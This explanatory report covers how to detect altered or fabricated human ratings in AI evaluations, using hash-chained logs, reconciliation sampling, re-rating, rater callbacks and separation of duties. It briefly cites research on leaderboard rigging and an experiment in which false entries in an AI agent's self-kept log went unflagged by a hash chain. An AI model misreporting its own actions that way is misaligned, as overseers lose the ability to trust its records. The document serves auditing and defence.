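Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, show that people can manipulate a leaderboard by choosing prompts that favour one model, even when every vote is honest. They suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Developers can also manipulate rankings through the models they submit. When wins by weaker models counted for less, the largest gain from this method fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The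 researchers also advise looking for accounts whose votes consistently help one model, but acknowledge that rigging is still hard to detect if many people share the work or falsify only some of their votes.

These studies simulated rigging with past votes, so they show what it could do, not that anyone has done it. A sudden change at the top of a ranking is poor evidence of rigging. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change the leading models on several leaderboards, so deleting some duplicates in good faith could have the same effect.

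Outsiders can't easily check how well Arena screens votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the company publishes its ranking software, logs changes to its methods and releases a fraction of its data. The policy doesn't explain how the company screens votes, so readers can't estimate how many honest votes Arena rejects or how many rigged ones it accepts.

### From an anomaly to a finding

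*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, gives a small example of how to handle an unexplained difference. In its companion arena, visitors see two outputs and pick the worse one or mark both. Its counter showed 1,587 accepted votes. Each vote involves two models, so the models' individual totals should have added up to 3,174, but they came to 2,914, which is 260 too few.

The researchers gave two possible reasons. The arena also included models outside their study, and it limited how many votes from each visitor counted towards the ratings. They couldn't tell which was right because the raw vote log was unpublished, so they used 2,914 rather than the larger figure as the sample size for their scores.

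With the log, an auditor could test both explanations. The table adds tampering for comparison, although nothing in the paper suggests it.

| Explanation | What the vote log should show |
|---|---|
| The arena included other models | All 260 missing entries belong to models outside the study |
| The arena limited votes per visitor | 130 whole votes are missing, all from people who voted more often than the limit allowed |
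| Somebody deleted votes to help a model | Most of the missing votes went against that model, including votes from people below the limit |

An auditor of ratings can follow the same steps:

1. List the explanations that could account for the anomaly, with help from somebody who knows the rating platform. Include honest ones that seem unlikely.
2. Write down what each explanation predicts in data that nobody on the audit has seen. A prediction that all the explanations share is useless for choosing between them.
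3. Obtain the raw record, preferably from the platform itself, and keep a dated copy. Do this before telling anyone who could change it.
4. Show the evidence to the person concerned and consider their answer before reaching a conclusion.

The person concerned may know something that the auditor doesn't. A coordinator might explain that the platform allowed half points, or that a batch of late corrections came from a review the client had requested. The auditor can then check that explanation against the records.

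A fair hearing requires telling the person which rows are in question and why, and giving them access to the data and enough time to examine it. An honest rater can't answer a notice as vague as "Our system detected unusual activity." Platforms have good reason to keep hidden questions secret, since details could help cheats avoid detection, but that doesn't justify withholding all the evidence from someone who may lose their income.

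Someone other than the auditor who found the anomaly should make the decision, because people tend to get attached to their own discoveries. The vendor has an interest in clearing its manager, while a client that can refuse to pay for a rejected batch would gain from a finding against the manager. If a lot of money or someone's job is at stake, the contract could name an independent person to decide.

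### Wrong data, altered data and deliberate tampering

An audit may find evidence that the data are wrong without showing that anybody changed them. It may also show that somebody changed them without showing who did it or why.

An auditor can show that data are wrong by pointing to an impossible value or a mismatch with the raw record, but the cause may be an honest mistake. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with ratings from a language model. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

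To prove that somebody changed the data, an auditor has to show how the change happened. The best evidence is an edit log, or two dated copies with good reason to think that one is the original. In the dispute over Gino's data, the two sides disagreed about whether one of the copies was the original. The auditor also has to rule out the possibility that software changed the scores automatically.

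Linking the change to a particular person is harder. A log can show which account made the change, but several coordinators may share that account's password. To show that the person acted on purpose, the auditor might look for messages about the target or check whether the person could see the running average. The auditor could also check whether the person made similar changes in batches that were passing comfortably.

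An accusation that combines several uncertain claims is less likely to be true than any one of them. Suppose that after two independent tests, an auditor puts the probability that somebody altered a batch of ratings at 72%. If somebody did, there is a 60% chance that it was a certain manager, and if the manager did, there is an 80% chance that it was deliberate. The probability that the manager deliberately altered the batch is then 0.72 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 35%. The auditor could say that somebody probably altered the batch, but not that the manager probably did it on purpose.

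More serious consequences should require stronger proof. Civil courts in many countries usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require much stronger proof. US federal rules on research misconduct use the civil standard, but they also require the person to have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. These rules don't govern commercial AI ratings, though a contract could include similar ones.

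A client can protect itself without proving misconduct. A 14% chance of alteration justifies asking for the raw record. If 18 scores in the export differ from that record and nobody can explain why, the client can reasonably set the batch aside or have it rated again. The client's report can state that 18 scores differ, all of them higher in the export, and that the original average missed the target. It should name a person only if the evidence about that person is strong enough on its own.

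## Record-keeping and re-checking that expose alteration

A client can discover that 18 delivered scores differ from the raw record only if somebody kept that record and nobody has rewritten it. Comparing the two files then shows exactly which scores differ, while statistical tests can only suggest that some were changed. When the manager in the earlier example raised six 2s to 5s, the chi-square test had about a one in four chance of detecting it, but a row-by-row comparison would find all six changes and recover the original average.

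### What the record needs to hold

The table shows a minimum record for one rating, using an invented example.

| What to record | Example | How an auditor can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Answer 117, with the prompt and the exact text on screen | Have somebody else rate the same answer |
| Rater | R32, a code for one person | Compare this person's ratings, or contact them |
| Value | 2, with the comment "two of the three dates are wrong" | Compare it with the delivered score |
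| Time | 4 March, 14:06:31, by the server's clock | Put events in order |
| Guideline version | 3.2 | Distinguish a new standard from a changed score |
| Each later change | 2 to 5 by coordinator C4, 6 March, 17:48; "rater misread the question" | Check the reason, and whether C4 applied it to similar cases |

The platform should record each change or deletion as a new entry and leave the old one in place. It should also keep a list of every task it issued, including unfinished ones.

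Clinical trials already have a similar rule. ICH (2025), which harmonises drug-trial rules between countries, revised its good clinical practice guideline in January 2025. According to the summary *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*, trial systems should document the first entry and every later change or deletion, with the reason where appropriate. The guideline also makes reviewing this history a planned activity, so someone reads it before a dispute begins.

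### How a hash chain exposes later edits

Somebody who can edit the ratings may also be able to edit their history. Hashes make this harder to hide. A *hash* is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype log that links such codes into a chain. For ratings, with one step added to involve the client, it would work like this:

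1. When a rater saves a score, the platform writes an entry with an identifier, the time and the rating.
2. It calculates a hash from that entry together with the hash of the previous entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.
3. When the batch closes, the platform sends the last hash and the number of entries to the client, who stores them where the vendor cannot change them.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning, notes the first one that doesn't match, and compares the last one with the client's copy.

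A toy rule shows why this works. It starts with a code of 1. For each entry, it multiplies the previous code by 10, adds the score, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. In the table, someone later changes the second score from 2 to 5.

| Entry | Original score | Original code | Score after the edit | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 |
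| 3 | 4 | 66 | 4 | 96 |
| 4 | 3 | 81 | 3 | 90 |

If the editor changes only the score, the auditor calculates 48 for the second entry but finds 45 in the log. An editor can make the log consistent again by recalculating all the later codes, but the last code is then 90, and the client's copy of that code is 81. Without an outside copy, the chain offers little protection against anyone who controls the whole log. The client also needs the number of entries, because a log with its last ten entries cut off is still a valid, shorter chain.

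The toy rule has only 97 possible codes, so an editor could easily find another set of scores that ends in 81. SHA-256, the method in the prototype, has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) found that the method takes tens of microseconds per event, so 200 ratings would add a few hundredths of a second at most. In 2,000 trials, the software detected every entry that Nakrani had changed, moved, inserted or deleted. He notes that this result follows from the design of a hash chain, so the trials mainly show that his program has no obvious faults.

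An auditor may need to check a single rating without seeing all the others. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a *Merkle tree* for a similar purpose. The software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash remains. With that final hash and eight others, an auditor can confirm that a particular rating belongs to a batch of 200. The auditor can also use the tree to verify that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged.

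### Entries that were false from the start

A hash chain exposes only changes made after the platform hashes a rating. If a coordinator logs in as a rater and enters a 5, the chain will preserve that false 5. The darkness study described earlier would have passed this kind of check, because the false answers were already in the survey platform's original file. A manager can also alter a score before the platform hashes it, and if the platform calculates hashes once a night, the manager can do this at any time during the day.

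A valid hash chain doesn't show that a log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents, excludes completeness from its goals because the system cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

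That experiment, reported in a preprint, was about the actions of AI agents. The same reasoning applies to ratings, because a vendor that writes its own log can leave out a rating before hashing anything. A client can prevent this by running the rating platform itself, or by receiving a copy of each rating from the platform as soon as the rater saves it. The vendor could still invent raters, but it couldn't discard a low score unnoticed.

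### Comparing delivered values with raw ones

*Reconciliation* means checking each delivered value against the raw record. The auditor first applies any conversion the client agreed to, such as reducing an eight-point preference to a choice between A and B, because otherwise every row will appear to differ. Software can then compare all the rows in seconds.

Sometimes an auditor can see the raw record only on the vendor's screen and has to check a sample by hand. If somebody changed 5% of the rows in a large file, a random sample of *n* rows misses every change with probability 0.95ⁿ. With 59 rows, this probability is 0.048, so the sample finds at least one change about 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the share of altered rows gives the approximate sample size needed for that detection rate, which is 60 rows for 5% and 300 for 1%.

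Smaller files need slightly smaller samples, because each row checked leaves fewer that could contain changes. In a batch of 200 with ten altered rows, checking 51 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the manager who needed only six changes, the auditor must check 78 rows for the same chance. For the red-team test in which somebody relabelled five of 1,000 attempts, the auditor must check about 450. A full electronic comparison is better when a handful of labels can decide the result.

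The auditor should choose the rows at random after the vendor has handed over the final hash, so that nobody can prepare those rows in advance. The auditor must also check in both directions. Looking up each chosen row of the delivered file in the raw record will expose changed and invented ratings, but never deleted ones. To find deleted ratings, the auditor has to start from the raw record or the list of tasks and look for each rating in the delivered file.

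Some mismatches are accidental. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* reports that staff in a trial of COVID-19 treatments checked 340,532 data fields against the original records and found errors in 1,234 (0.36%). At that rate, a batch of 200 ratings would contain fewer than one error on average. The rate should be lower for ratings, because software exports them and nobody has to copy them from medical notes. Six mismatches in such a batch, all upwards, would therefore need a good explanation.

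Other evidence from trials supports checking the source as well as running statistical tests. *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring* classified errors by how they could have been detected. About 40% of the errors in the most important data could have been found only by comparing the data with the source.

Checking data against source records is slow and expensive in medicine. Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, needed an average of 51 minutes per participant, and *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* cites estimates that it accounts for 25–40% of a trial's cost. AI developers have much less excuse to skip reconciliation, because the two files they would compare are usually electronic.

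### Having new people rate the same outputs

Re-rating can reveal problems that reconciliation can't, including scores from invented raters and scores that real raters inflated because managers told them to be generous. The auditor gives new people the same outputs and guidelines, hides the earlier scores, and compares the results. Differences are hard to interpret because honest people also disagree. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues had trained researchers extract details from the same papers, two people's answers matched only 79.2% of the time, and they differed most where a paper was vague. Raters are unlikely to agree more often than that about the quality of a chatbot's answer.

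Suppose the auditor gets one new score for each output and subtracts it from the delivered score. If single scores have variance *σ*² and two people's scores for the same output have correlation *ρ*, the difference has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of *δ* with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor needs about

*n* = 6.18 × 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*δ*²

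outputs. The variance in the example batch was 1.28, and the manager's edits raised the average by 0.09. The table gives the number of outputs for three levels of agreement. Getting three new scores per output reduces the number of outputs but increases the total number of new ratings.

| Correlation between two raters | Outputs, one new score each | Outputs, three new scores each |
|---|---|---|
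| 0.3 | 1,370 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 980 | 650 |
| 0.8 | 390 | 260 |

A single batch of 200 is too small in every case. With a correlation of 0.5, re-rating the whole batch once would detect the shift only about 30% of the time. An unlimited number of new raters would raise this only to just under 50%, because they cannot remove the chance variation in the original scores. An auditor could pool five batches if the manager adjusts every week. Larger shifts can be detected with far fewer outputs, about 90 for a shift of 0.3 points.

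The new raters may be stricter than the vendor's, which can also look like tampering. The auditor can allow for this by giving them outputs from batches that nobody had a reason to alter as well, and checking whether the gap between old and new scores is larger in the suspicious batches. This requires about twice as many outputs from each group.

The other effect is regression to the mean. Suppose an honest vendor with a true average of 3.91 delivers a batch that averages 4.00 by luck. If the correlation is 0.5, about half of the extra 0.09 came from the outputs and half from the raters. New raters will remove the raters' half, so the average will fall by about 0.045 without any tampering, which is half the shift the auditor is looking for. Selecting batches for re-rating at random, before anyone sees their averages, avoids this problem.

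### Calling raters back

Survey companies sometimes contact a sample of respondents again to confirm that the interview took place. A client could do the same with raters. If ten of a vendor's 100 raters don't exist, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

The questions should cover things a rater would remember, such as which days they worked, roughly how many tasks they did, and whether anybody asked them to raise their scores. Asking them to confirm individual scores is much less useful, since most people in Wu's experiment didn't object to choices they had never made.

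A failed call to a rater proves little, because contractors change phone numbers, ignore unknown callers and leave projects after a few weeks. A successful call isn't conclusive either if the vendor supplied the contact details, because a coordinator can pose as an invented rater. Real raters may also protect a manager who decides whether they get more work. The client should therefore get contact details when raters register, call them without the vendor present, and promise not to pass on their names. The short live task suggested earlier would be better evidence, although it would not show who did past work.

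### Keeping the target away from the ratings

Checks detect altered ratings after the fact, but dividing the work can remove some of the motive and opportunity to alter them. The table shows one way to divide the work for a batch of ratings.

| Person | Duty | What they should not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Enter ratings and correct their own mistakes before the batch closes | See the target or the running average |
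| Vendor's coordinator | Assign tasks and propose corrections | See the target or the average, or overwrite a saved rating |
| Reviewer | Approve corrections under the written guideline | See which decision would help the result |
| Analyst | Calculate the average from a read-only copy | Edit the record |
| Client's manager | Set the target and file the exclusion rules before collection starts | Change either after seeing the ratings |

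Filing the exclusion rules in advance also meets the first of the four tests of legitimate cleaning. Some of the other divisions are harder to maintain, especially at a small vendor. People in separate roles can also collude, but more people would have to keep the secret, and the log will still record who made each change.

The strongest evidence that such arrangements work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. In the unreformed system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within it. An audit typically cost about 24,000 rupees, too little to cover the necessary measurements,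 which suggests that auditors never took some of them.

For about half the factories, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor at random, so the factory could not look for a lenient one.
- They paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Survey researchers call such repeats *back-checks*.
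- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a different choice of auditors doesn't explain the result. The factories also reduced their pollution.

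Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, back-checks give an auditor little reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still brings in customers. A client that adds random re-rating but still lets the product team choose and pay the evaluators might therefore benefit much less.

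The first three changes transfer fairly well to AI ratings. A client's safety team could assign the vendor, pay a fixed price per completed rating and re-rate a random share. A fixed price rewards rushing, so the team would also need to check the quality of the work. The fourth change, pay for accuracy, is riskier because ratings can depend on preference, whereas pollution has a physical level that two instruments can measure. A rater who honestly prefers blunt answers would lose money for disagreeing with the re-raters. Pay for accuracy is easier to defend on questions with known answers.

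### Choosing which batches to check

Nobody can re-rate everything, and clinical trials have tested ways of deciding what to check. In *central monitoring*, a trial's headquarters compares data from all participating hospitals and sends staff to those whose data look unusual. The evidence for central statistical monitoring is mixed, although *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, describes it as proven to improve several indicators of data quality.

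de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, studied 1,111 trial sites that software had flagged and staff had investigated. By the end of the investigations, 83% had less unusual data, compared with 56% of flagged sites in two older trials without such monitoring. The comparison rests on only 43 older sites, and the researchers include employees of the company behind the software. The 56% figure also shows how often flagged sites improve without this kind of monitoring, partly through regression to the mean. Finally, a site whose data look more typical does not necessarily have more accurate data.

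Other researchers checked the accuracy of flags by visiting both flagged and unflagged sites. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, matched 42 flagged cancer-trial sites with 42 similar unflagged ones. Visitors found new serious problems at 88.1% of the flagged sites and 81.0% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers excluded problems with renewing patients' consent, the figures were 85.7% and 59.5%, a significant difference. Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015), in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, found a clearer difference, with problems at 11 of 12 flagged sites and 2 of 9 others, but they studied far fewer sites.

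Checking less can still be enough. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 213 trial sites to extensive checks or lighter ones adapted to each trial's risks. Independent auditors found serious problems about equally often in both groups, although the lighter checks used less than half the resources. In some trials, almost every patient's file had a problem under either approach, which the researchers attribute partly to overly complicated trial rules. *Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies* (2021), a Cochrane review, describes targeted and central monitoring as promising but says the evidence is limited.

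These studies mostly counted mistakes and broken rules, so they don't show how well central monitoring finds deliberate tampering. But many of the unflagged hospitals also had serious problems, so a client could spend most of its budget on batches that the statistical tests flag and the rest on a random selection. The random selection would also show how often the tests miss something.

### Cost, privacy and surveillance

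Logging and full reconciliation cost little once the software exists, but re-rating requires people. At five minutes each, 980 new ratings take about 82 hours, which costs roughly \$1,600 at \$20 an hour, or \$4,100 for experts who earn \$50. Detailed expert work costs more. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that checking and agreeing on the details of 72 rating tasks took €6,300 of staff time, or nearly €90 per task. A client might reasonably reserve re-rating for results that decide a launch or a large payment.

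The record can also harm raters. A log with exact times shows when and how fast a person works and when they take breaks. A manager could use it to punish slow, careful people. Comments on sensitive topics may reveal a rater's politics or health. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who want researchers to disclose more about raters, warn against collecting sensitive personal data when it is unnecessary or unsafe.

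Detecting adjusted ratings doesn't require much personal information, because the most important entries record what managers did to the scores. The log can use a code in place of each rater's name, with the names kept in a separate file that few people can open. If a rater asks for their name to be erased, the platform can delete it from that file without breaking the hash chain, though the law may require it to erase more. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each entry and lets the owner reveal entries one at a time, which would let an auditor read the disputed ratings without seeing everyone's history.

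A published hash can leak the score in an entry. Anyone who knows the rest of the entry can hash it with each of the five possible scores and see which result matches. Adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

Detecting fabricated ratings is more intrusive, since it may involve device data, network addresses or records of copying and pasting. Webcam recordings and continuous screenshots would put every honest rater under constant observation, and they would not catch a manager who edits the file afterwards. A client should first try hidden questions and random re-rating, which test the work without this surveillance.

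### What published evaluations disclose

Most readers of a published AI evaluation never see its raw record and have to rely on what the researchers disclose. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* reviewed 284 papers and gave credit for any information on a topic, however brief.

| Information | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | About 30% |
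| Payment | 29% |
| Procedures to ensure the quality of ratings | 22% |
| Filtering of the data | 6% |
| A power calculation to choose the sample size | 0% |

More than half the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details the researchers looked for. The 6% figure matters most for detecting adjustment, because a reader can't tell whether the other teams kept every rating or removed some without saying so. Reported agreement is a weak safeguard on its own, since replacing outlying scores may increase it. Researchers should calculate agreement from the raw record.

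*VISTA* (2025), a paper on checking facts in conversations, is an example of fuller disclosure. Its raters were native English-speaking undergraduates with training in linguistics, recruited through a departmental mailing list. They worked independently, and their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha. To preserve anonymity, the researchers did not release the raters' instruction video, so readers can't see everything the raters were told.

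Even careful disclosures can contain figures that don't match. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* reports its raters' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% in its methods description and 73% in an example paragraph it recommends to other researchers. The figures may come from different rounds of training, but an outsider would need the individual answers to check.

Reporting rules may have a limited effect. The main association for research on language technology introduced a checklist in 2022, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement in reporting. Reporting had already been improving, and it kept improving more slowly afterward. Medicine has similar gaps. Of 386 published trial protocols that mentioned monitoring, only 8% fully described its scope, its frequency and who would do it, according to *Lack of transparent reporting of trial monitoring approaches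 in randomised controlled trials*.

Buyers can ask for more than researchers publish. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam suggests asking who judged the outputs, whether they saw a model's suggestion first, which written rules they followed, how often they disagreed, and when the reference answers were last updated. The answers would not reveal an adjusted rating, so a buyer should also ask how many ratings were changed or excluded after the rater saved them, who did it and why, and what the average was before the changes.

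A developer that can't release individual ratings could still publish the last hash of its rating log alongside the result. If a court or an auditor later obtains the log, they can check whether it has changed since the hash was published.
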